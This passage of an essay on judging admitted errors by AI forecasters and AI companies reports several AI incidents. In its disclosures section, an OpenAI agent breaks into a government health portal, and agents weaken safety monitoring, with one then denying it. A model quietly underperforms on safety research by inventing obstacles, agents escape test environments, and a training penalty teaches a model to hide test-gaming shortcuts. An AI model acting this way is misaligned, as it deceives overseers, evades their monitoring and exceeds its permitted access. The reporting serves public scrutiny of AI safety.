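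Karnofsky didn't concede that the forecast had led to bad funding. He argued that a 10% chance within 15 years was reason enough to act urgently, and said he had spent a lot of time asking what the organisation should do if only ten, five or three years remained. Another commenter supported him by citing a 2016 document, in which Karnofsky had written that a chance above 10% within 20 years was important to making AI risk as high a priority as he planned. Karnofsky also thought that following the advice of people with shorter timelines would often have been worse, because many of them wanted less spent on policy.

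Yudkowsky was unimpressed and compared the funder to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who, just as the passengers start looking for the lifeboats, announces a 10% chance that it will sink within the next week. He thought the forecasts did harm by reassuring people, whatever the grants were for.

One testable suspicion in the thread was that Open Philanthropy had waited to publish shorter timelines until such views were respectable. Its report by Tom Davidson, which had shorter timelines than Cotra's, came out in early 2023, two months after ChatGPT. Someone who had worked on the report replied that the basic model was in place by December 2021 and that a nearly final version was ready well before ChatGPT came out.

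Nobody in the thread settled who could speak for the organisation. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Open Philanthropy staff member lukeprog wrote about a related question that "no single institutional view exists". This is probably true of any large funder, and it means that staff can always tell a critic that someone else held the mistaken belief. Grants are easier to attribute because the organisation makes them as a whole. Karnofsky allowed that there may have been bad decisions but didn't name any. An institutional account of the error would list the grants that Open Philanthropy made or refused because it expected AGI later, and explain which it would now decide differently.

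### What the law requires of AI companies

Two laws matter most here. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most computationally expensive AI models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers:

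- theft of a model or loss of control over it, if this causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

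Under both laws, incident reports go to officials, not the public, so when a company publishes an account of a failure, readers usually can't tell whether it has also filed a report. SB 53 does require large developers to publish a safety framework. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about how well they are following it, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

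### OpenAI's disclosures

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT *sycophantic*: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users reported that it was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had fallen short and listed some remedies. Willison (2025), a software developer, had called this account "relatively thin", and was delighted by the much fuller one that OpenAI published on 2 May.

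OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), disclosed that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well, but none of the release checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the good results and launched the model despite the testers' concerns, which it later described as "the wrong call". It also thought that training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the influences that kept flattery in check. It promised to treat problems of this kind as grounds for stopping a launch.

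Users had forced OpenAI to admit that the update was bad, but they could not have known about the testers' warning, and OpenAI could have left it out. A good way to judge a post-mortem is to look for embarrassing facts like this one that outsiders could not have discovered.

OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 were mostly about AI agents. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In the most serious one to become public, an agent broke into an Australian government portal for health data in June, but the government didn't learn of this until September. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Publishing a list of 19 cases is more open than confirming only those that journalists find. But the three-month delay was a failure by people at the company, which an account of the agent's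 actions alone wouldn't explain.

SB 53 may not have covered the Australian case, because an intrusion that injures nobody doesn't clearly fit the definition. Two cases OpenAI described on 20 October come closer to fitting it. Agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. The legal duty depends partly on the explanation, because the law covers deception of this kind only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

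On 4 November OpenAI reported a problem that outsiders would have struggled to find. Its model GPT-6 Astra was doing worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the tasks described as safety research and 16% in the others. An earlier model showed essentially no gap.

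This is a damaging admission for a company that uses its own models in safety research. OpenAI also conceded that its monitoring systems had mostly missed the behaviour and that it hadn't found the exact cause. In partial defence, it said that many of the tasks were ethically doubtful, such as teaching models to evade monitors, and that openly refusing them would arguably have been right. No outside discovery seems to have prompted the report.

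Disclosing incidents can bring regulatory scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic revealed in 2026 that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly within the month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research. A company that had kept quiet might have avoided this scrutiny, so a reader shouldn't conclude that the companies that publish the most incidents are the least safe.

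### Google's training mistake

In October 2026, Google reported that its staff had accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning during one training run. Developers often read this reasoning to catch a model taking shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of solving the problem, and penalising what it writes there may teach it to hide them. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

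Google disclosed this in a safety document for a new model, apparently without outside pressure, and gave figures that other developers can learn from. The admission was also convenient, because Google used it to support its existing policy of not penalising written reasoning. That doesn't weaken the evidence, but a company can more easily publish a mistake that supports its policy than one that casts doubt on it.

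### Anthropic's safety policy and METR's review

Anthropic has a published safety policy with tests and thresholds that it promises to follow. In October 2024, after its first review of its compliance, it reported a few lapses. For example, it had completed one set of tests three days late, and some tests had left out standard techniques that might have drawn slightly better performance from its models. Anthropic found these lapses itself and judged that they posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and that the policy should be more flexible. The second conclusion deserves some caution because a more flexible policy is easier to follow.

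A more important disagreement arose in November 2026. METR, whose estimate of faster progress at Anthropic led the *AI 2027* team to revise its forecasts, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that it understated how much progress was accelerating. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress sped up by AI, which applies if the company observes or expects the speed-up.

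On 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock market flotation that it had met the threshold. Securities law requires companies to tell investors about material risks in such filings. Anthropic said it based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It therefore accepted the consequence under its policy without conceding that the acceleration had already reached that level, or that its August report had been wrong.

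Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR access to internal data, which METR needed to make its estimate. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers can see that an outside reviewer disagreed with the August report and that Anthropic changed its position on the threshold soon afterwards, but they can't check how large the understatement was, or whether Anthropic would have done so without the review and the flotation.

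## Checking what changed after the admission

People who admit a mistake should usually change something as a result. They may revise a probability, switch methods, widen the range of outcomes they consider likely, or change a decision. They should also put a correction where readers of the original claim will see it. How much has to change depends on the error. Someone who misremembered a date only needs to correct it, but a forecaster who calls a model broken and then reuses it without fixing it hasn't acted on the admission.

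Changes in a commentator's views are easy to check when they give numerical forecasts. In July 2022 Eli Lifland, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. He raised his probability of transformative AI arriving by 2036 from a bit more than 10% to about 20%, and moved his median arrival date from 2060 to about 2050.

A change of mind is harder to measure when someone describes it only in words. In January, the podcast host Rob Wiblin explained why people had come to expect AGI later (*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, 2026). The forecast date on Metaculus had moved from July 2031 to November 2033 in a year. One of his reasons was that most of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them longer to think, which would soon cost too much. By July, Wiblin thought the January episode might be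 "the worst-timed thing I've ever published" (*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, 2026). He withdrew part of the argument because Redwood Research had found that AI's costs stayed at about 3% of a human's as tasks got longer.

Wiblin's conclusions changed too. In January he would have been "pretty shocked" if AI research were fully automated in 2027, but by July he could imagine it. He estimated that his timeline had shortened by about a year. In 2023 he had declined to sign a well-known letter calling for a pause in AI development, but he now argued for limits on dangerous research practices. However, he remembered his old claim as milder than it was. In July he recalled saying that longer thinking might explain "more than half" of the gains, but in January he had said more than two-thirds. Redwood's finding refutes his conclusion that the cost would soon hold AI back,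 but it doesn't refute either figure.

### Why the next revision should be unpredictable

Forecasters who use evidence well can't know in advance which way they will revise a probability. To see why, let H be a claim, such as "AGI will arrive by 2030", and let E be evidence that may or may not turn up. P(H | E) is the probability of H once E has turned up. The rules of probability require that:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

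The right-hand side is the average of the forecaster's possible next probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is. Therefore:

average next probability − P(H) = 0

Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a *martingale*. The rule is also known as *conservation of expected evidence*.

For example, suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, and a company is about to release a new model. She thinks the model has a 40% chance of being impressive, and that an impressive model would raise her probability to 45%. To be consistent, she must plan to drop to 20% if it isn't impressive, because 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 20% = 30%. If she expected to end up at 35% either way, she should say 35% now.

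A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that the forecaster is revising too little each time. Professional forecasters often do this. William Nordhaus proposed a test of this kind in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987) and found that economic forecasters tended to follow one revision with another in the same direction.

A forecaster can also change their estimates too much. If someone starts at 50%, the squares of all their changes, including the final jump to 0% or 100%, should add up to 0.25 on average. Four changes of 25 percentage points would reach that total. A forecaster who regularly exceeds it is probably over-reacting to news.

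The rule applies to probabilities, but published AI forecasts are often median dates, which can drift even when the forecaster has made no mistake. Suppose AGI has the same 13% chance of arriving every year. The median is then always about five years away, so it moves a year later with every year that passes without AGI. This effect can't explain a run of revisions towards *earlier* dates. Where a forecaster has given probabilities for one fixed date, it is better to compare those.

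### The records of two forecasters

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have published enough of their past median forecasts for when AGI will arrive that readers can try the test on them. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. The AI Futures Project reported that, as of April 2026, both medians had shifted to dates about a year and a half earlier.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
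|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | No record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
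| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Both men have moved their forecasts earlier again since April. In August, a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog quoted Kokotajlo's AGI median as November 2028 and his chance of AGI by the end of 2027 as 23%. In November, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 35% to 65%, so Kokotajlo's probability had risen by at least 12 points in three months. Later that month, Kokotajlo told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not in 2027". The other guest, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation.

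Kokotajlo's first four revisions all moved his median earlier. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, four in a row would go the same way one time in eight. Lifland's first five also moved earlier, and five in a row would go the same way one time in 16. Neither run is rare enough to show much. The two men also work together and react to the same news, so their records aren't independent tests.

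Kokotajlo's whole record looks more suspicious. He moved his forecast earlier four times, then later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, then earlier three times. Randomly shuffling those 11 revisions would produce three or fewer blocks of consecutive moves in the same direction only about 3% of the time. This suggests that he sometimes takes several steps to reach a view he could have reached in one.

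But the 3% depends on how often Kokotajlo happened to write a number down. His four moves to later dates may have been one gradual change of mind that he recorded four times, and the last two, from the end of 2029 to "2030" and then to December 2030, partly reflect rounding. The largest revisions also come from the weakest data. Lifland reconstructed the 2018 and early 2020 medians from Kokotajlo's statements that machines had a 30%, then a 40%, chance of matching human intelligence by 2040, which turned a change of ten percentage points into a change of 20 years. The November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", which isn't the same event as AGI.

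A run can also come from one large surprise, if its consequences keep appearing for months and each one is new information. The reasons a forecaster gives for each step help distinguish this from under-reaction. Lifland can't remember exactly why he moved to 2038. He attributes the move to 2035 at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines, which is weak evidence about AI. His moves to 2032 and 2031 relied partly on early versions of the *AI 2027* timelines model, and corrections to that model then helped push him back to 2033. So part of his run came from a faulty calculation rather than under-reaction.

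The forecasters also clarified their question in August 2026. Their supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. According to the AI Futures Project, all their forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which gives earlier dates than allowing for a slowdown would. The difference between an August median and an older one may therefore reflect this new assumption as well as a change of mind.

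The test would be much stronger if, every quarter, the group published its probability of AGI by the same fixed date. Ten consecutive revisions in the same direction would happen by chance only about one time in 500. The group has tentatively planned quarterly updates, and it subtitled its April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Its forecast had moved to later dates in 2025 and to earlier ones in 2026, as the group said it might, but a forecaster can revise in both directions and still be slow each time.

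### Admitting the same error again

Ajeya Cotra put "again" in the title of her March review. She later decided that AI had also overtaken a mathematics forecast from the same set, though in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) she called this more ambiguous than she had assumed. A second admission of the same error can mean that the forecaster ignored the first lesson, applied it too weakly, or missed the second time for a different reason. Readers can find out which by comparing the stated lesson with the next forecast.

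Cotra probably applied the lesson of her low 2025 revenue forecast to her next one, though mostly in the range she gave, and the change is easy to miss if you compare only her central forecasts. For 2025 she predicted that the leading AI companies would reach about $17 billion a year, 3.6 times the starting figure in the AI Digest survey, and they reached $30.5 billion. For December 2026 she predicted $110 billion, again 3.6 times the previous figure. The second forecast was more aggressive than the matching multiple suggests, because the survey's starting figure was too low, so her first forecast implied less growth than it appeared to, and because tripling revenue is harder for a large company than for a small one. She also gave a wide range for 2026, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion.

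Lifland also used a lesson, but it worked against him. In April 2025 he had set his date later than his model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes, and that turned out well. He did the same in August 2026, but by a smaller amount because he trusted the new model more. Then in November he was surprised to find AI moving faster than the model had projected. Undiscovered mistakes can move a date in either direction, so it would be safer to widen the range than to shift the middle. His range was already wide. In August, Lifland and colleagues published his 10th percentile for full automation of coding as June 2027 and his 90th as October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ran only from January 2027 to April 2030.

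Some forecasters state in advance what would change their minds, which makes the follow-up easier to judge. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's April update, someone who appears to have co-written it named several kinds of evidence that could change the forecast, including good studies of how much AI speeds up programmers and the revenue from AI coding tools. The group's August model used both speed-up and revenue.

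A lesson can also be a rule for future forecasts. Todd found that he and most other forecasters had underestimated the pace of AI progress for 18 months. He calculated that readers would have done well to take what AI company leaders expected within six months and allow six to 18 months for it. Anyone can test that rule on the leaders' next predictions. If forecasters have adjusted by the right amount after a series of low forecasts, some of their later misses should be too high and others too low.

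### Why corrected claims keep circulating

Even a good correction doesn't undo the original claim. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still blamed the paint and gas when asked, for example, why there had been so much smoke. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. It shrank when the correction also offered another cause, such as arson, so a correction should give readers an explanation to replace the error.

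Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies of the effect in a 2020 review. On average, corrections removed most, but not all, of the influence of false information. They worked better when they came from the source of the original claim, and worse when people had already heard the claim several times or the correction came late. These studies mostly tested short news-like stories, so the results may not apply exactly to forecasts. But they suggest that people who correct themselves have an advantage over outside critics, and that this advantage shrinks if they wait.

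The confusion over *AI 2027* fits this pattern. The authors published the scenario on 3 April 2025 and added a note on 22 November explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median. By then many people had heard that they were predicting AGI in 2027. After newspapers misreported the change, they published a full history of their medians in January 2026, yet Voss repeated the error nine months later.

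Besides explaining themselves, the authors changed their forecasting website to show Kokotajlo's inputs first instead of Lifland's. People who read only the newspaper won't see a correction on the authors' own site, but their messages to the newspapers had little effect. A commenter then advised the authors to approach the writers and their editors directly.

### Visible and silent edits

The safest correction is a dated note near the top of the original, with the old wording still legible. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the introduction of *AI 2027*, where new readers will see it, and included the date and reason. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a similar note, marked "Added Jan 2026", in its first paragraph. Striking through the text, as Yarrow Bouchard did with one of her comments about Yudkowsky, shows which words the author has withdrawn, though it can make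 a long passage hard to read.

Notes can go out of date as well. The one in *AI 2027* links to the group's "latest forecasts", which are figures from January 2026. Someone must have changed the link after November without changing the date on the note. In April the group moved its medians to earlier dates, but the link still led to the January figures, so readers who followed it to check for revisions would have found outdated forecasts.

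A *silent edit* changes the text without any notice. Fixing a spelling mistake doesn't need a notice, but changing a number can lead two readers to quote different figures from the same article. The AI Futures Project's August update circulates in two versions. One puts Chinese AI about seven months behind the best American models and the other about four, and neither marks the figure as changed. The difference matters little here, because both versions judge the scenario's prediction of a six-month gap to be basically right, but readers can't tell which figure the AI Futures Project now believes.

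Deleting the original is usually worse, because quotations from it survive elsewhere and readers lose the context they need to judge whether those quotations, or the author's later account of the error, are fair. Scientific journals normally leave a retracted paper online and mark it as retracted. An author may have good reason to remove something dangerous or private, but can still replace it with a dated notice of what was there and why it was removed.

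## How far an admission should change your trust: the calculation

After checking what a source said, why it was wrong and what it changed, a reader still has to decide how far to trust its other claims. The source made a mistake, which counts against it, and it reported the mistake, which may count in its favour. Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a probability when evidence arrives, shows which matters more:

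odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Here, the *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the source is reliable divided by its probability if the source is unreliable. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds that the source is reliable, and a ratio of 0.5 halves them.

### An error that the reader didn't know about

Suppose reliable sources get 20% of their claims wrong and admit 80% of those errors, while unreliable sources get 50% wrong and admit 20%. These figures are invented for illustration. Multiplying them gives the chance of each outcome for a single claim.

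| Outcome | Reliable source | Unreliable source | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is right | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| The claim is wrong and the source admits it | 0.16 | 0.10 | 1.6 |
| The claim is wrong and the source doesn't admit it | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.1 |

A reader who starts with 50% trust in a source should raise it to 62% if the source admits an error, but lower it to 9% if the reader finds an error the source hasn't admitted. With these numbers, an admitted error raises trust as much as a correct claim does.

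If unreliable sources instead admit 60% of their errors, the probability of an admission is 0.16 from a reliable source and 0.30 from an unreliable one. The ratio is 0.53, so the reader's confidence that the source is reliable should drop from 50% to 35%. Reliable sources are still more willing to admit an error, but unreliable ones make so many more errors that most admissions come from them.

To get the general rule, let e be the error rate and a the share of errors admitted, with R for reliable and U for unreliable sources:

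likelihood ratio = (e_R × a_R) / (e_U × a_U)

This is above 1, so that the admission raises trust, only if:

a_R / a_U > e_U / e_R

In the example, unreliable sources err 2.5 times as often as reliable ones, so an admission should raise your trust only if reliable sources are more than 2.5 times as likely to admit an error. If reliable sources admit 80% of their errors, unreliable ones must admit less than 32% of theirs.

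### An error that was already public

The ratio of 1.6 is the product of 0.4 for the error (0.20/0.50) and 4 for the source's willingness to admit it (0.80/0.20). A reader who already knew about the error has applied the first factor and lowered their estimate from 50% to 29%. The admission then multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the estimate to 62%.

An admission of a public error raises trust as long as reliable sources admit such errors more often than unreliable ones do. Even if unreliable sources admit 60% of them, an admission raises the reader's estimate of the chance that the source is reliable from 29% to 35%. When MIRI reported in 2020 that its private research had largely failed, outsiders learned of the failure and the admission together, so both should affect their trust. By the time Geoffrey Hinton conceded his mistake about radiologists in 2025, anyone who remembered his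 forecast could see that it had failed, so only the admission was new.

An admission should raise your trust less when the source had little choice about making it, as after a lost bet. If 95% of reliable sources and 90% of unreliable ones would admit the error, the admission multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by only 1.06. A quick admission could even lower those odds if opportunists apologise at once to please an audience while careful people take time to check whether they were wrong.

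### Honesty and accuracy

So far we have assumed that sources who are seldom wrong are also the ones who admit their errors. But accuracy and candour may be unrelated. Suppose that accurate sources are wrong on 20% of claims and inaccurate ones on 50%. Suppose also that candid sources admit 80% of their errors and evasive ones 20%, and that all four combinations of accuracy and candour are equally common.

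| Kind of source | Before | After an admitted error | After an unadmitted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and candid | 25% | 23% | 6% |
| Accurate and evasive | 25% | 6% | 23% |
| Inaccurate and candid | 25% | 57% | 14% |
| Inaccurate and evasive | 25% | 14% | 57% |

After an admission, the chance that the source is candid rises from 50% to 80%, while the chance that it is accurate falls from 50% to 29%. The chance that it is accurate would fall to 29% without an admission too, because in this calculation a source's accuracy doesn't affect whether it admits an error. A reader therefore has good reason to believe what the source reports about its own work and mistakes, but should still check its forecasts.

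*Honest but Wrong*, by Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), similarly separates honesty from truth. In their example, a legal assistant relying on an outdated rule tells a client that she has 30 days to appeal, then learns that the limit is 15. The original statement was honest and doesn't become a lie. They prove that a duty to be honest when speaking never requires the assistant to correct the statement, so they add a duty of "persistent honesty", which forbids letting someone go on believing what you no longer believe. A commentator breaks this duty only after noticing the error, so an unadmitted mistake may reflect inattention rather than dishonesty.

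Accurate advice can also hide a lack of integrity. Pavesi and Scotti (2017) consider a politician's adviser who is biased towards an interest group but gives her honest opinion anyway. Her advice will probably be correct, which shows the politician that the adviser is able but doesn't reveal her bias.

### What spoils the sum

Readers rarely know how many claims a source has made. With the original error rates, each error multiplies the odds by 0.4 and each correct claim by 1.6. Suppose a mistakes page lists all five of a source's errors. If the source made ten claims, the ratio is 0.4⁵ × 1.6⁵, or about 0.11, which is strong evidence against it. If it made 20 claims, the ratio is 0.4⁵ × 1.6¹⁵, or about 12, which is evidence in its favour. Claims that tend to be right or wrong together should count as fewer claims.

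A source that never makes a checkable claim has no errors to admit, so the reader has nothing to put into the formula. The source's reputation may still benefit. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) models an analyst who chooses whether and when to predict an event. An expert may learn the answer and, if so, reports it at once, while a quack can only guess. Both care only about their reputations. In equilibrium, a silent analyst's reputation gradually improves, and any prediction lowers it until the outcome is clear.

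Suppose the event has two equally likely outcomes, an expert has a 40% chance of learning the answer early, and a quack guesses early half the time. An observer who starts out 50% confident that an analyst is an expert should move to 55% if the analyst says nothing and to 44% if the analyst makes a prediction. If the prediction comes true, the observer's confidence should rise to 62%. If the prediction fails, it should fall to zero, because experts in the model speak only when they are certain.

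That last assumption doesn't fit AI forecasters, who are often wrong for good reasons. The model also works only if the most highly regarded analysts earn disproportionately more, which is plausible for public commentators. In the model, analysts gain trust by staying silent, but commentators who avoid checkable claims are seldom silent. They may talk constantly in terms too vague to grade, and because a quack can do that as easily as an expert, they haven't earned the same trust.

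Sometimes a good expert avoids a definite answer because nobody could know it. In *I Don't Know*, Backus and Little (2018) assume that good experts can answer only some questions and bad experts can answer none. Checking whether predictions come true isn't enough to make experts admit ignorance, because an expert who doesn't know might guess correctly. Honest admissions become possible if people can later establish that the question was unanswerable, since only a good expert would have recognised this. For AI, that means asking specialists whether anyone could have answered the question with the evidence available at the time. They may disagree, and their own reputations may be at stake.

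Other admissions are for show. A source with ten errors can pick the least embarrassing one and write about it at length. If nearly every source would do this, reliable or not, the admission has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The same idea applies to apologies, which, according to a VoxEU column, restore trust only if they are hard to make. Ho (2012), in *Apologies as Signals*, sets out a formal model and finds that apologies are more frequent in long relationships and early in them. A commentator with a new audience to keep may therefore apologise more readily than an established one, whether or not he is more reliable.

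Readers also tend to hear only about famous errors, which sources find hardest to deny. Suppose one error in ten makes the news, and a source admits 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. Its overall admission rate is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10%, or 18%, but a reader who sees only the errors in the news would estimate 90%.

The people who admit errors aren't typical of those who make them. Someone with a secure job or a new employer who welcomes the change of mind has less to lose, and someone who wrote down forecasts with dates has more to admit. People who were badly wrong may stop writing about the subject. Suppose that secure commentators admit 80% of their errors and insecure ones 20%, however reliable they are. If 60% of reliable commentators are secure and 50% of unreliable ones are, the two groups admit 56% and 50% of their errors. If the error was already public, admitting it multiplies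 the odds that the commentator is reliable by only 1.12, because the admission is mostly evidence that the commentator is secure.

### Cheap talk and silence

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that carry no direct penalty and that nobody can verify. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982, in which an informed sender and a receiver want somewhat different things. To apply it to admissions, suppose a miss can be any size from 0 to 1, with all sizes equally likely, and the source wants readers to think it was 0.1 smaller than it was. If readers believed exact figures, the source would understate the miss, so readers don't believe them. At most, the source can credibly tell readers whether the miss was above or below 0.7.

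Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) find that experts who care only about their reputation for ability generally can't convey everything they know. At best they can send a coarse message such as "high" or "low". This fits commentators who call themselves "somewhat wrong", but it doesn't fit an admission that quotes the old forecast and the result, because readers can check both.

Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, distinguish a restaurant's calorie counts, which scientists can check, from a doctor's stated belief that a patient is ideal for a clinical trial, which might reflect a referral fee. When a commentator admits an error, readers can usually check how large it was, but the commentator's account of what they were thinking at the time is harder to check and might reflect their own interests.

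If information is verifiable and cheap to disclose, economic theory implies that audiences should treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The sender earned more if the receiver guessed high, and the receiver earned more for guessing accurately. In theory, secrecy collapses step by step:

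1. If everyone stayed silent, receivers would guess the average, 3, so senders with a 4 or 5 would do better to reveal it.
2. Silence would then mean 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so senders with a 3 would reveal it.
3. Silence would then mean 1 or 2, so senders with a 2 would reveal it.
4. Only senders with a 1 would have no reason to speak, so receivers should assume that silence means 1.

In an experiment with 324 participants, about 95% of senders whose number was 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet. Silence helped them because receivers weren't suspicious enough of it. Play matched the theory only when people swapped roles and learned the true number after every round, and readers of AI commentary seldom get such feedback.

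The theory also assumes that the audience knows there is something to disclose. In the game every sender had a number, but a commentator who admits nothing may have made no mistake. With the original figures, a reader who can't check the claim will hear no admission 84% of the time from a reliable source (0.80 + 0.04) and 90% of the time from an unreliable one (0.50 + 0.40). The ratio is 0.93, so a single claim with no admission should barely change the reader's trust. Ten independent claims without one would halve the odds that the source is reliable. Sources may also keep quiet because they fear lawsuits, or because being open now would make later silence harder to explain. Some avoid learning bad news, for example by never scoring their old forecasts.

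Timing also matters. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) models a sender whose situation can go from bad to good and who can't prove when a piece of evidence arrived. The sender discloses good evidence immediately but bad evidence late and in bursts, and the bad evidence lowers the audience's opinion at once. If a commentator suddenly admits several old errors, a reader should count each one in the year it was made instead of concluding that the commentator has just become unreliable. The reader can do this when the original statements are dated, unlike the evidence in the model.

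### When changing one's mind signals ability

*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who adjusts an investment over time and wants to look like a fast learner. More able managers have more precise information, and the market judges ability by how much each manager's investments change. At first, a large move away from expectations suggests good information, so managers make larger changes than their information justifies. Later, a large change suggests that their earlier decisions were wrong, so they react too little to new information.

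The model fits a commentator who becomes known for a startling forecast and then defends it for years. But in the model, the market learns from changes in the investment, whereas readers can also compare a forecast with events. Someone who revises slowly may be protecting a reputation, as in the model, or may just be cautious.

In Prendergast and Stole's model, admitting an earlier mistake always hurts a manager's reputation. Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, shows that it can help if information improves over time. An adviser gives an answer, receives better information, and answers again. Later the truth comes out, and the adviser's future pay depends on how able he seems. Able advisers have better information than mediocre ones. When their information also improves more, they are more willing to trust the second piece of information if it contradicts the first.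 Mediocre advisers then sometimes repeat their first answer, gambling that it was right.

Suppose an able adviser's information is right 70% of the time at first and 90% later, while a mediocre adviser's is right 50% of the time at first and 60% later. The table shows the likelihood ratios in favour of the adviser being able.

| What the adviser did | If everyone answers honestly | If mediocre advisers repeat their first answer in 40% of conflicts |
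|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Wrong, then right | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Right, then wrong | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Wrong both times | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Changed the answer, truth not yet out | 0.68 | 1.13 |
| Kept the answer, truth not yet out | 1.32 | 0.94 |

If everyone is honest, even a correct change of mind counts slightly against an adviser, because able advisers are less often wrong at first. A correct change becomes a good sign when mediocre advisers are often too stubborn to change. With these figures, if mediocre advisers stick to their first answer in more than 32% of conflicts, changing is a better sign than consistency even before anyone knows the truth.

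Li finds that changing one's mind is the better sign when pay rises steeply with perceived ability, as it may where a wrong decision would be catastrophic, such as in a war or financial crisis. In routine work, such as short-term forecasts of consumer demand, consistency may be the better sign. The distortion can be large even when able advisers are very rare. In one of her examples, one adviser in a thousand is able, and mediocre advisers get a worthless first piece of information and a second that is 90% accurate. When the two conflict, mediocre advisers still repeat their first answer half the time.

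AI risk resembles the high-stakes case, but two of the model's assumptions fit it poorly. The first is that advisers know how able they are. Commentators on a technology with few precedents may not know this about themselves, and in Li's model, when advisers don't know their ability, consistency always signals ability. The second is that the truth comes out at the end, whereas nobody yet knows when AGI will arrive. Li's result also depends on the adviser giving the first answer before the new information arrives. An adviser who gives both answers afterwards can make them match, so a change of mind is good evidence only if the original view is on record.

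*Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2025) extends Li's approach to two experts and finds that learning that a colleague agrees can encourage a forecaster to disregard new evidence against her first forecast. AI forecasters regularly see one another's numbers, so an early consensus could make all of them slower to revise.

### Original thinkers and cautious ones

One objection to all these calculations is that they favour timid people. As Richard Ngo argued in defending Yudkowsky, original thinkers tend to have more misses than people who never make big claims.

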